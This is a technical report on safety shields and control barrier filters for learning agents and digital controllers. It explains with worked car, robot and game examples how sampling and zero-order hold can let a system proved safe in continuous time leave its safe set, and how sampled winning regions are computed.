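# From continuous-time safety proofs to shields that act in discrete steps

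## Winning regions, shields and controllers that act in steps

A shield is software that sits between a decision-maker and a machine that could do harm. The decision-maker is often a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error with a numerical reward. When the agent proposes an action, the shield passes it on if it is provably safe and replaces it with a safe one otherwise. Control engineers call much the same device a safety filter.

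The proof usually assumes that time is continuous and that the controller reacts at every instant. A computer, however, reads its sensors at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. This difference alone can allow an accident even when the shield's proof is correct. Explaining why requires some terms, mostly from game theory.

### The safety game

The state x of a system contains the numbers that matter for safety, such as positions and speeds. It evolves by a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u, w), where a controller chooses u and an opponent chooses w. The opponent stands for everything the controller does not choose, such as gusts of wind, a slippery road or another driver. Some states are unsafe, and the controller loses if the system ever enters one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on a standard way to solve such games, uses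 two aircraft as its example. One is the controller and the other is the opponent, and a state is unsafe when they are within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation required by US aviation rules.

The opponent has an advantage because at each instant it may adapt to the controller's present choice, though it may not foresee later ones. Real wind does not adapt to the controller, but Bansal and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a guarantee against every possible disturbance must hold against whichever one happens to be worst for the choice just made.

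The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does. It can be computed by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a score. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the unsafe set, negative inside that set. The score of a run is the smallest value of l along it, which the controller tries to maximise and the opponent tries to minimise. Let V(x) be the score from x when both play optimally. The winning region is then the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, work mostly without an opponent and call this region the maximal safe set, because no control signal can prevent failure from a state outside it. Conventions differ on whether the region includes the edge V(x) = 0. Wang and colleagues include it, while *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026)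 excludes it.

When there are finitely many states and actions and the players take turns, the winning region can be computed without calculus. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation for a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks. The algorithm first marks every cell that holds a building. It then marks each cell from which, whichever action the drone picks, the wind can carry it into a marked cell. It repeats this second step until no new cell qualifies. The unmarked cells form the winning region, and the running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

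### A car and a line

For example, a car must stop before a line d metres ahead. It can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² or brake at B = 4 m/s², and braking a stationary car keeps it at rest. There is no opponent, unless we interpret B as the weakest braking the road surface might provide. The state is (d, v), where v is the car's speed, and a state is unsafe if d < 0, meaning the car is over the line.

From speed v, a braking car travels v²/(2B) before it stops. The car is therefore safe exactly when

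d ≥ v²/(2B),

which at 20 m/s means 400/8 = 50 metres. At 49 metres the car has broken no rule and has already lost. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, make the same point about a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked and lethal at high speed. Since the speed enters as a square, halving it to 10 m/s moves the boundary in to 12.5 metres.

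The function h(d, v) = d − v²/(2B) is the distance that would be left over if the car braked at once. It is also the score V of the car's game when l is simply d, because braking at once is the safest thing the car can do. Under an acceleration a, h changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − va/B.

Braking (a = −B) makes this zero, so a car that brakes on the boundary stays on it and stops exactly at the line. Accelerating (a = A) makes it −v(1 + A/B), or −30 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s. Accelerating therefore uses up the reserve h quickly, but a controller that monitors h continuously can accelerate until h reaches zero and brake from then on. A controller that checks h only at intervals may cross the boundary before its next check.

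### From the winning region to the shield

Cano and colleagues define a shield's strategy as a rule that assigns a set of permitted actions to every history of play. The strategy wins if it always permits at least one action and never permits an unsafe run. The most permissive winning strategy allows every run that any winning strategy allows, and it forbids an action only when safety could no longer be guaranteed afterwards.

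*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes this strategy in continuous time. Strictly inside the winning region, every control is safe because the controller can still switch to another before the state leaves the region. On the boundary, only controls that keep the state from crossing it are safe. A shield enforces this rule by replacing the agent's unsafe actions, and for the car the replacement is always braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which brought the idea to learning agents, requires a shield to enforce the safety specification and to interfere with the agent as little as possible.

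Designers also choose when to switch the shield on. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) call a shield a pre-shield if it is active while the agent trains, so that the agent learns only from safe behaviour. They call it a post-shield if it is switched on after training, to correct an agent that trained without it. Könighofer and colleagues use the same two terms for the shield's position. Their pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and their post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen. Both can also be active during training. From here on, this report uses the terms to refer to timing.

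The timing can matter a good deal. Brorholt and colleagues trained an agent to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing. The average cost, which the agent had to keep low, was 6912 with a pre-shield and 11371 with a post-shield that picked at random among the safe actions. They suggest that the post-shielded agent may have learned a strategy that depends on unsafe moves and works badly once the shield blocks them.

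### One cycle of a digital controller

Now put the car's shield on a computer and follow it through one cycle. First it measures distance and speed. The continuous-time proof supposes that the controller knows the state at every moment, whereas the computer knows it at the instants 0, T, 2T and so on, where T is the sampling period. Next the reading travels to the processor. The proof supposes that the controller acts on the present state, but at 20 m/s a reading 50 milliseconds old shows the car a metre farther from the line than it really is. (Delay of this kind needs a game of its own, which Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, builds into the shield.)

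Many shields then look the state up in a table that has one entry for each cell of a grid. This breaks the assumption that the controller can tell any two states apart, because the table gives the same answer for every state in a cell. For example, a cell that spans speeds from 20 to 21 m/s contains cars that need 50 metres to stop and cars that need 55. The processor then takes time to decide, while the proof assumes that the decision is instantaneous.

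Last comes the hold. The actuator keeps the chosen action constant until the next decision arrives, a scheme known as zero-order hold. If π is the controller's rule, the input at time t is

u(t) = π(x(⌊t/T⌋·T)),

where ⌊t/T⌋ rounds t/T down to a whole number. The proof had allowed the input to change at any moment. As *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out, the continuous-time safety condition relies on an input that the controller computes and applies continuously. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes the same fault as an error in the state. Between readings, the controller in effect responds to x + e, where e is the difference between the last state it measured and the true one, and a rule that was safe for x need not be safe for x + e.

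The winning region itself may also be invalid for a digital controller. A state belongs to the region if some control signal keeps the system safe from there, but that signal may be one that no computer can produce. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) concludes that a region computed for inputs that may vary freely in time gives no guarantee for a system whose inputs must stay constant over each period.

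Moving the whole model to discrete time is a common workaround, but it changes what "safe" means. Brorholt and colleagues call a run safe if its state is safe at every decision point, so a car could cross the line and come back between two readings and still count as safe. Wang and colleagues use a similar definition in their discrete-time theory, but remark that in practice one should also consider safety between steps.

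### Soundness and permissiveness

A shield is sound if it keeps every run of the real, continuous-time system safe, including between readings. A shield that always brakes is sound but prevents the car from going anywhere, so shields are also judged on permissiveness, which is how many of the truly safe states and actions they allow. A shield that mistakes a safe state or action for an unsafe one is less permissive but only wastes an opportunity, whereas the opposite mistake compromises soundness and can cause an accident.

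There are several ways to measure permissiveness. One is the volume of the region that the shield accepts, which *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) treats as the main sign of how conservative a filter is. If the true winning region is known, one can also use the false-unsafe rate, which is how often the method labels safe states unsafe. Another measure is the set of actions the shield allows in each state; *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the most permissive shield as the one that makes this set largest in every state. One can also count how often the shield intervenes, or measure how well the agent does its task.

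These measures can rank shields differently. Wang and colleagues tested several safety filters on a simulated car on a race track, running 100 trials of each and measuring progress by the number of gates passed. With the numerically computed maximal safe set, the car passed 80 gates on average and never crashed. With a learned barrier function (a function that is non-negative on the safe set and whose rate of decrease the filter limits), it passed 90 gates without a crash, even though the false-unsafe rate was 37%. On a harder vehicle model, the car passed 132 gates with the method that certified the largest region, about 51% of the drivable states, and 159 with a barrier function that certified 27%. This is probably because the filters limited how fast the function could fall at every state, not only at the boundary, so the function's shape in the interior affected the driving as much as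 the size of the region did.

Counting interventions can also mislead. When Brorholt and colleagues tuned their post-shield for car-following to intervene as rarely as possible, interventions fell from 13.5 to 11.4, but the cost rose by 3.7%. When they tuned it for cost instead, the cost fell by 5.3% and interventions rose to 17.4. The volume of the region and the number of actions allowed per state are more informative for comparing the shields themselves, since neither depends on how a particular agent behaves.

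### What a learning agent loses

A stricter shield can lower reward. In one experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package past some buildings in gusty wind. Under shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk of collision over the next 20 steps, it learned to fly between the buildings. Under a shield that tolerated no risk, it took a longer route around them and earned less reward. This loss comes from requiring zero risk, so any drone that met the requirement would have it. Whether the shield itself lowers reward further is a separate question.

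*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not prevent an agent from learning a near-optimal safe policy. The proof applies to Markov decision processes, models that move in steps and in which the next state depends, partly by chance, on only the current state and action. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the state in the winning region, and a filter is perfect if it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An agent that uses the same perfect filter in training and deployment never leaves the winning region. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes still converges with the filter in place. If a policy scores within ε of the best possible score in the filtered process, then applying the filter to its actions gives a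 score within ε of the best safe policy's.

The proof relies on the fact that, as the agent's proposal ranges over all actions, the filter's output ranges over exactly the safe ones. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same problem as choosing the best safe action, with the same optimal value in every state.

By the same reasoning, a filter that forbids some safe actions limits learning to the best policy it still permits. For example, if the car is rewarded for stopping at the line as soon as possible, the optimal policy is to accelerate up to the boundary and then brake. The car can learn this policy under the perfect filter, but a shield that enforces h ≥ 10 keeps it at least ten metres from the line, however long it trains. The permissiveness of a shield therefore deserves as much attention as its soundness.

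The theorem covers only the perfect filter, although Oh and colleagues speak of a "sufficiently permissive" one. It assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time, that the winning region is non-empty and closed, and that every training episode starts inside it. The dynamics and rewards must stay fixed, the rewards must be bounded, and future rewards must count for less than present ones. The learning algorithm must still explore enough with the filter in place. The result concerns the limit of training and gives no information about how long the agent takes to get there.

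Their experiments, on two simulated driving tasks, used learned approximations in place of a perfect filter. One version simulated each proposed action and accepted it only if the robot could then reach a safe stop. It had no violations across five training runs per task, and its agents performed as well as or better than the unfiltered ones. Another version, which relied on a learned value function alone, allowed some violations. These results are encouraging for approximate filters, but they cover only two tasks. The theorem also assumes that the filter knows the exact current state, and it ignores what happens within a step, so a car that crosses the line and returns within a single step counts as safe.

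## How a held action leaves a region proved safe

Even with exact sensors, instant decisions and nothing opposing the car, the shield can let it cross the line, because the car keeps taking the last action the shield approved until the next reading.

### Half a second of acceleration

Suppose the sampling period is T = 0.5 s, and the car takes a reading 50.1 metres from the line while travelling at 20 m/s. It needs 50 metres to stop, so h = 0.1 metres. The state is strictly inside the winning region, where the continuous-time rule allows every action, so the shield accepts when the agent proposes to accelerate.

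A controller that monitored h continuously would reverse this decision almost at once. Under acceleration h falls at 30 m/s, so a reserve of 0.1 metres lasts about 3 milliseconds. The computer takes its next reading after 500. By then the car has covered

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

and reached 21 m/s. It is 39.85 metres from the line and needs 21²/8 = 55.125 metres to stop. The shield now brakes, but the car crosses the line at about 11 m/s and stops 15.275 metres past it.

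The continuous-time rule allows acceleration here because the car could accelerate for 3 milliseconds and then brake, but a computer that decides twice a second cannot switch to braking that soon.

Filters that use a numerically computed winning region also switch too late. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) tries to correct this by enlarging the set of states the filter treats as lost, so that the filter intervenes one time step earlier. Safety improved substantially, but with every step length tested, some runs still failed because the underlying computation assumed that the input could change at any moment. Oddly, more runs succeeded with a step of 0.2 s than with 0.1 s. According to the paper, this is probably because the enlargement grows with the step and gives more protection than the late switching alone requires.

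### A barrier condition checked only at samples

The car's rule is abrupt, since it permits everything until h reaches zero. A control barrier function (CBF) gives a more gradual rule. In its simplest form the filter requires

ḣ ≥ −αh

at every state, where α is a positive constant. The smaller h is, the more slowly it may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every instant, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

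The system ẋ = u, whose state x is a single number, is safe while x ≤ 1. With h = 1 − x, the condition becomes u ≤ α(1 − x). Suppose α = 10 and T = 0.2 s, and the agent starts at x = 0 and always takes the largest input the filter allows. Its first input is u = 10. In continuous time the limit on u would tighten as x approached 1, but holding the input for 0.2 s carries the state to x = 2. There the filter requires u ≤ −10, so the next input returns the state to 0. The state then alternates between 0 and 2 forever, and every second reading is unsafe.

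The sampling period that avoids this follows in one line. If the filter enforces u ≤ αh at reading k and the system holds u for T, then

h_(k+1) = h_k − Tu ≥ (1 − αT)h_k.

When αT ≤ 1, the factor in brackets is not negative, so h stays at or above zero. When αT > 1, the largest admitted input takes the state out of the safe set from any point strictly inside it. The reserve would last 1/α if it kept falling at the fastest rate now allowed, and the hold must not last longer than that. For α = 10, the limit is 0.1 s. A designer who must use T = 0.2 s can lower α to 5, but this forces a slower approach to the boundary.

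Barrier conditions designed for discrete time already include this limit. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) uses the condition h_(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h_k with 0 < γ ≤ 1, where γ corresponds to αT here.

The threshold is exact only because h is a straight-line function of x and x moves at a constant rate during each hold. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, treat the case in which x is a vector and h may be curved. They prove that

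h_k ≥ (1 − αT)^k h_0 − μ(T)/(αT),

provided that 0 ≤ 1 − αT < 1 and the sampled states stay in a bounded region. Here μ(T) is the largest error that one step can introduce by treating h as straight. It shrinks faster than T, so the last term vanishes as T goes to zero, but at any positive T the bound allows h to end up slightly negative. Yang and colleagues use the result to justify applying a continuous-time filter while a humanoid robot trains in simulation, where steps are typically 0.01 s or shorter. The bound covers only the sample times.

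The car shows how the simple threshold can fail because of curvature. Take α = 2 and T = 0.5 s, so αT = 1. At 20 m/s, the barrier condition allows full acceleration when h is at least 15 metres, which puts the car at least 65 metres from the line. If the car accelerates from exactly 65 metres, half a second later it is 54.75 metres away at 21 m/s and needs 55.125 metres to stop. It will overshoot the line by 0.375 metres, entirely because of the speed it gained during the hold.

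### States where the filter does not react

A barrier filter restricts the input only through the input's effect on ḣ. For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, that rate has two parts,

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u,

where L_f h is the rate at zero input and L_g h measures how strongly the input changes it. Where L_g h is zero, u drops out of the condition, and a filter that finds the condition met will pass any input at all.

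For the car, L_g h = −v/B, which is zero when the car is parked. If it is parked with its bumper exactly on the line, then h = 0 and ḣ = 0 for any pedal input, so the barrier condition allows full acceleration. After half a second of full acceleration, the car is 0.25 metres over the line, moving at 1 m/s, and needs another 0.125 metres to stop.

The usual continuous-time theorem rules out such states by assuming that L_g h is never zero. Designers often fail to check this assumption, which is a fault here along with the hold. But in continuous time the filter would be inactive only for an instant, since L_g h stops being zero as soon as the car moves, whereas the hold keeps it inactive for a whole sampling period.

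Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, studied this problem in simulation and on a small quadrotor. Their simulated system was a linear model fitted to quadrotor data, with an ellipse as its safe set. The agent always proposed the input −0.1. The filter steered the system close to states where L_g h = 0 and then began to chatter, switching rapidly between inputs as far apart as −3.20 and 2.04. The system then left the safe set, even though the filter updated the input every 0.001 s.

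They propose three remedies:

- **A penalty near inactive states.** The filter normally picks the admissible input closest to the agent's proposal π(x). The modified filter minimises ½‖u − π(x)‖² + (r/(2‖L_g h‖²))‖u − π_safe(x)‖², where π_safe is a backup controller known to be safe and r is a weight. As L_g h approaches zero the second term dominates and the backup takes over. This needs almost no extra computation, but a backup that never leads the system away from the inactive states will stay in charge permanently.
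- **A moved safe set.** Rotating or shifting the set also moves the inactive states, ideally to places where the agent's own behaviour is harmless. The designer must then verify the new set, because the transformed function may no longer be a valid barrier function.
- **A safe set with flat sides.** Several linear functions replace the single curved one, each chosen so that the input always affects it. The resulting set must be convex, and it can be much smaller than the original.

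In the flight tests, the filter had to keep a sinking Crazyflie 2.1 quadrotor off the floor, with a sampling time of 0.167 s. The drone started from a hover at about 1.25 metres, and the agent then commanded 5% less thrust than hovering requires. With the standard filter, the thrust correction jumped between −14% and +37% of the drone's weight, and the drone left the safe set. The penalty reduced this range to between −0.16% and +2%, and the drone stayed inside. With the rotated set, the drone settled into a hover without chattering. With the flat-sided set, it briefly left the new, smaller set but not the original one. Brunke and colleagues suspect either an inaccurate model or the long sampling time. The paper shows trajectories for each method but not failure rates, so the tests show that the remedies can work, but not how often.

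Inactive states are hard to avoid with a single barrier function. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) shows that a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary has inactive states whenever the input always acts in the same direction. Somewhere on the boundary, that direction runs along the surface, as the direction of a ball's axis does at its equator. One of the paper's examples is a mass at rest at the edge of an elliptical set of allowed positions and speeds. Any outward push passes the filter and takes the mass out of the set, however short the sampling period. A hard enough inward push does the same, because the mass picks up too much speed.

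Their solution develops the idea of using several functions by choosing two curved barrier functions whose inactive states never coincide, so that at least one always responds to the input. In a simulation at 10,000 updates a second, the filter with a single function chattered and left the safe set, while the filter with both did neither. A quadrotor flown at 60 updates a second gave the same result. Their proof of safety under a held input requires much stricter conditions than the filter seemed to need in these tests. At 100 updates a second, those conditions left the simulated filter with no admissible input, although it behaved well without them.

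### What faster sampling can do

A car that accelerates for one period from 20 m/s loses 30T + 1.5T² metres of reserve. If h was barely above zero at the reading, nearly all of this loss becomes overshoot, which is about 3 metres at T = 0.1 s, 30 centimetres at 0.01 s and 3 centimetres at 0.001 s. If the car starts from 50.1 metres with T = 0.001 s, the shield accepts acceleration four times in a row, and the fourth leaves the car 2 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop. If the shield accepts acceleration at every positive h, a reading can fall just before the boundary, and the action then carries the car across.

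*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* gives a general version of this trade. If the filter uses the condition ḣ ≥ −αh, then h stays above −d provided that

T ≤ αd/(LλB),

where L bounds how sharply the controller's output changes with the state, λ bounds the size of L_g h and B bounds how fast the state moves. Every tolerated violation d > 0 thus has a sampling period that achieves it. Setting d = 0 gives T = 0, so the formula never certifies the original safe set. It is only a sufficient condition, and a particular controller may do better, but in the paper's cruise-control simulation a car that started on the boundary violated safety at every sampling frequency shown.

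Engineers call this weaker guarantee practical safety. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) defends it on the grounds that, at high sampling rates, violations between samples can be inconsequential and may be too small to detect. Protecting against them makes a controller more conservative, and reducing that conservatism usually takes very high sampling rates, which may excite behaviour that the model leaves out. This argument does not make the shield sound, but it is reasonable when crossing the boundary by a few centimetres does no damage. It is much weaker if the unsafe set begins at a wall, because even a small violation then means a collision.

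The available rate may also be low for reasons unrelated to the processor. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* cites clinical trials of blood-glucose control in which patients could receive insulin only every 30 minutes. *SAFTER* (2026), a safety filter for a four-legged robot, updates its commands ten times a second. The paper states that its continuous-time theorem does not cover the time between updates.

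Testing at a fine time step does not extend a continuous-time proof to discrete steps either. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) gives a continuous-time safety theorem for its planner, and none of its simulated trajectories left the safe set at a step of 0.002 s. But the paper warns that the theorem does not directly carry over to the stepped simulation, where a large step can cause a violation that would not occur in continuous time.

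### Safe at every reading, unsafe in between

None of the car's available actions makes h rise, so if h becomes negative between two readings, it is still negative at the second, and the shield detects the violation. Other systems can leave the safe set and return before the next reading, so a shield can miss the violation.

If a robot passes a round pillar of radius 1 metre at 4 m/s and its position is read every 0.1 s, it travels 0.4 metres between readings. If two successive readings both place it on the pillar's edge, the straight path between them cuts 2 centimetres into the pillar. Halving the period reduces the depth to 5 millimetres. A safety check based only on the readings would miss the collision in both cases, and so would a winning region computed for a model that contains only those instants.

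In motion planning, this is called an intersample collision. *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, 2025) describes it for a vehicle that moves in straight segments around obstacles with flat sides. The basic constraint requires the vehicle to be beyond at least one side of each obstacle at every time step. A vehicle that is below an obstacle at one step and to its right at the next satisfies the constraint, even if it drove through the corner. An established fix requires both positions to be beyond the same side, which is safe but rules out some direct routes and can add a step at a corner. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira instead require a single point on the path to be beyond both sides. That point splits the path into two pieces, each entirely beyond one side, so neither can touch the obstacle.

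A vehicle that can turn and accelerate during a step also needs a bound on its motion. In *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) simulated a wheeled robot that had to pass a circular obstacle to reach a target, with T = 0.1 s. When the robot started out heading straight for the obstacle, or 15 degrees off that line, a standard continuous-time filter let it cross the obstacle's boundary. They attribute the crossings to holding the input between readings, and note that the danger grows with the sampling period, the speed of the dynamics and the steepness of the barrier function. A filter that allowed for motion between readings prevented the crossings, but from those two headings it reached a point where no input satisfied all its constraints. Only a version with an adjustable constraint brought the robot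 safely to the target from every heading tested.

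## The winning region when the controller acts in steps and its opponent does not

To avoid dead ends like the one Liu and colleagues' robot reached, a designer has to know which states a controller can win from when it must hold each action for a period T. This game differs from the continuous one because the opponent can still act at any moment.

### Who moves first, and who sees what

When players take turns, the one who moves second has the advantage of seeing the first move, so a cautious designer makes the controller move first. In continuous time the order is less clear, as Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) explain in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*. The controller sees the state at all times, so it can detect the effect of the opponent's choice at once and respond arbitrarily fast, even if it nominally moved first.

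The usual solution is to give the opponent a strategy δ, which takes the controller's whole input signal u(·) and returns a disturbance signal w(·). The strategy is non-anticipative if any two input signals that agree up to time t get answers that agree up to time t. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses this definition to make precise the rule that the opponent may not foresee later choices. With l(x) again the signed distance to the unsafe set, the score from x is

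V(x) = inf_δ sup_u inf_t l(x(t)),

where inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, or the limits approached when no exact minimum or maximum exists. The opponent has to reveal its strategy first, which looks like a handicap. But the strategy already contains an answer to everything the controller might do, and Kaynama and colleagues note that the opponent keeps a slight advantage.

If the game runs from time t to a fixed end, the score V(x, t) satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

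min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w) } = 0,

with V = l at the end. Safety filters such as *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) are built on an equation of this kind. V can never exceed l, because the score includes the present distance. Where V is below l, the worst moment is still to come, and the second term keeps the score constant along a run in which both sides play optimally.

The expression max_u min_w lets the opponent see the controller's current choice. Isaacs' condition states that this makes no difference:

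max_u min_w p·f(x, u, w) = min_w max_u p·f(x, u, w) for every state x and vector p.

The condition holds whenever f is the sum of a part that depends on u and a part that depends on w, such as an engine's push plus the wind's. It fails for ẋ = uw with u and w both in {−1, 1}, because whoever sees the other's choice decides which way the state moves. The left side is then −|p| and the right side is |p|. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012) prove in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* that such games still have a single value if the players may randomise over ever finer divisions of time.

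If Isaacs' condition holds and the game's dynamics and boundary are regular enough, the value of the game is the same whichever player gets to respond to the other. *Escaping two moving sensing disks* (2026) defines the value of a pursuit game both ways, with pursuers who respond continuously to the evader and with an evader who responds to them, and the two values are equal. This result also requires both players to see the state. In *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014), each player has private information, and the value no longer solves the usual equation in the usual sense.

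Under Isaacs' condition, the opponent gains nothing by seeing the controller's choice an instant early. But when the controller holds an action for a whole period, the opponent has that long to exploit it, and the condition does not prevent this.

### The sampled winning region

Let S be the safe set. The sampled winning region W is the largest set that satisfies

W = { x ∈ S : there is an action u such that, if the controller holds u, then for every signal w(·) the run stays in S throughout [0, T] and is in W at time T }.

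The definition does not need non-anticipative strategies, because the controller fixes one value for the whole period. The opponent therefore knows the controller's input in advance and can choose any signal in reply.

W appears on both sides, so one computes it in rounds, much as in the example of the drone among the buildings. The computation starts with W₀ = S. Each round keeps only the states from which some action, held for one period, keeps the system safe throughout and is certain to bring it into the previous round's set. If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is W.

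In *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013) call this region the sampled-data discriminating kernel, or the sampled-data viability kernel when there is no opponent. Both names come from viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system's state inside a set.

### A system that keeps all its states or none

A point moves on a line with ẋ = u + w, where the controller chooses u and the opponent chooses w, each from −1 and +1. The safe set is |x| ≤ r. Isaacs' condition holds because u and w are added.

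In continuous time, the controller can win from every safe state. It can push left until the point reaches −r, then right until it reaches r, and keep alternating. While the controller pushes left, the opponent can double the point's speed to 2 or stop it, but cannot move it right. A full crossing takes at least r seconds, so after its first switch the controller never has to switch more than once every r seconds. However, it must switch exactly when the point reaches −r or r, and the opponent can affect when that happens.

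Suppose the controller must hold each push for a period T. If it pushes left from x, the opponent can bring the point to any position between x − 2T and x by the end of the period. Holding −1 is therefore safe for one period exactly when x ≥ 2T − r. By symmetry, holding +1 is safe exactly when x ≤ r − 2T.

If T ≤ r/2, these two ranges cover the whole safe set. Every safe state then has a safe action, and the point is still in a safe state at the next reading. The first round therefore removes no states, and the controller wins from every safe state.

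If T is between r/2 and r, the first round removes the middle, |x| < 2T − r, where neither push is safe for a full period. The states nearer the edges remain. From those on the right, only a push to the left is safe, and the opponent can then stop the point in the middle. The same argument applies on the left with the directions reversed, so the second round removes all the remaining states. If T is larger than r, the first round removes every state.

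For example, take r = 1 and T = 0.6. The controller reads x = 0.5 and pushes left. The opponent also pushes left for 0.25 seconds, which brings the point to 0, and then pushes right to keep it there. At the next reading the controller must choose a direction, and whichever it chooses, the opponent pushes the same way. After 0.6 seconds the point is at distance 1.2 from the centre, outside the safe set.

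The opponent can do this only because it can change its push between readings. If it also had to hold each push for T, then when the controller pushed left, the opponent could only keep the point at x or move it to x − 2T. With r = 1 and T = 0.6, a point at 0.5 would end at 0.5 or −0.7, and both positions still have a safe action. For every T between r/2 and r, the controller would win from all safe states with |x| ≥ 2T − r. A designer who modelled both players in steps would therefore conclude that the controller could win from most of the safe set when T = 0.6, although a real opponent could win from every state in it.

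When T > r/2 there are no winning states, so adding a margin to the shield cannot help, because a margin only makes it accept fewer states. The designer has to change the system, and the choice of actuator matters. If the controller may use any push between −1 and +1, the longest workable period doubles to r, because the controller can push gently near the middle. If it has only two settings, each twice as strong, the longest workable period falls to r/3, because a strong push held too long carries the point further in the wrong direction.

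Both pushes are safe where |x| ≤ r − 2T, so the controller has a choice of action in fewer states as the period T grows. With r = 1, both are safe within 0.8 of the centre at T = 0.1, but only at the centre at T = 0.5. When T is greater than 0.5, there are no winning states.

### A car that loses only actions

The car behaves quite differently. If it holds an acceleration a for T and still has speed afterwards, it can stop before the line exactly when

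d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

The first two terms are the distance it covers before the next reading, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. At v = 20 m/s and T = 0.5 s, the thresholds are as follows.

| Action | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Distance then needed to stop | Allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (−4 m/s²) | 9.5 m | 18 m/s | 40.5 m | 50 m |
| Coast (0 m/s²) | 10 m | 20 m/s | 50 m | 60 m |
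| Accelerate (2 m/s²) | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 55.125 m | 65.375 m |

Braking is still allowed from 50 metres, the same distance as in continuous time, so sampling removes no states from the winning region. This is true at every speed and for every sampling period, because the best continuous-time response is to brake until the car stops, and a computer can produce that signal exactly. Sampling only restricts the allowed actions. A continuous controller could accelerate anywhere beyond 50 metres, but this one may not accelerate in the last 15.375 metres before that boundary. The car that accelerated at 50.1 metres and overshot the line would have had to brake.

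These thresholds are exact for the car. A barrier function usually covers the same loss with a cruder margin, which is simpler to compute.

The contrast depends on whether the controller has an action it can safely hold. Mitchell and colleagues observed something similar about the double integrator, a mass whose acceleration is the input. Once the mass starts to decelerate, the best input stays constant until it stops, so sampling changes little. To make the problem harder, they multiplied the input by cos(2πx₁), where x₁ is position, so that the best input changes sign every half unit of distance. The position had to stay within 4.5 of the centre and the speed within 2. They compared continuous control with sampling periods of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and found that the system became less controllable as the period grew.

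### Computing the region and the actions it permits

To compute one round, Mitchell and colleagues add the held input to the state. The pair (x, u) then evolves with u̇ = 0, and only the opponent can still make choices. They find all pairs from which no disturbance can take the system out of the current set within one period. They keep each state x that appears in at least one of these pairs, and a shield may allow any action u paired with that x.

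They also identify a free region, where the shield need not check the agent's action because no input signal could take the system out of the computed safe set within a period. For the car at 20 m/s and T = 0.5 s, the free region begins at 65.375 metres. Between the free region and the edge of the safe set, the shield can allow every safe action, only those that do not bring the state closer to the edge, or only the one that takes it furthest inside. Mitchell and colleagues consider the stricter rules useful because the computed set is conservative, so a strong correction may return the system to the free region.

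Their method is cautious partly because it requires a run to stay inside the previous round's set for the whole period, whereas the definition of W requires only that the run stay in S and end in the previous set. This matters in one of their examples, where a particle falls at speed 1 through a Y-shaped passage and can steer sideways at up to speed 1. The arms of the Y slope at 45 degrees, so the particle must steer at full speed along the lower edge of an arm, and it must stop steering when it reaches the vertical leg.

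Suppose the controller takes a reading every 2 seconds. From the point (4, 4) on the right arm, the particle reaches the junction after 4 seconds, just as a reading arrives, and the controller straightens the particle's course. From (1, 1), the particle reaches the junction after 1 second and hits the far wall before the next reading. The winning states therefore form separate patches along the arms, with losing states between them. The original method discards all of these patches if it runs for enough rounds.

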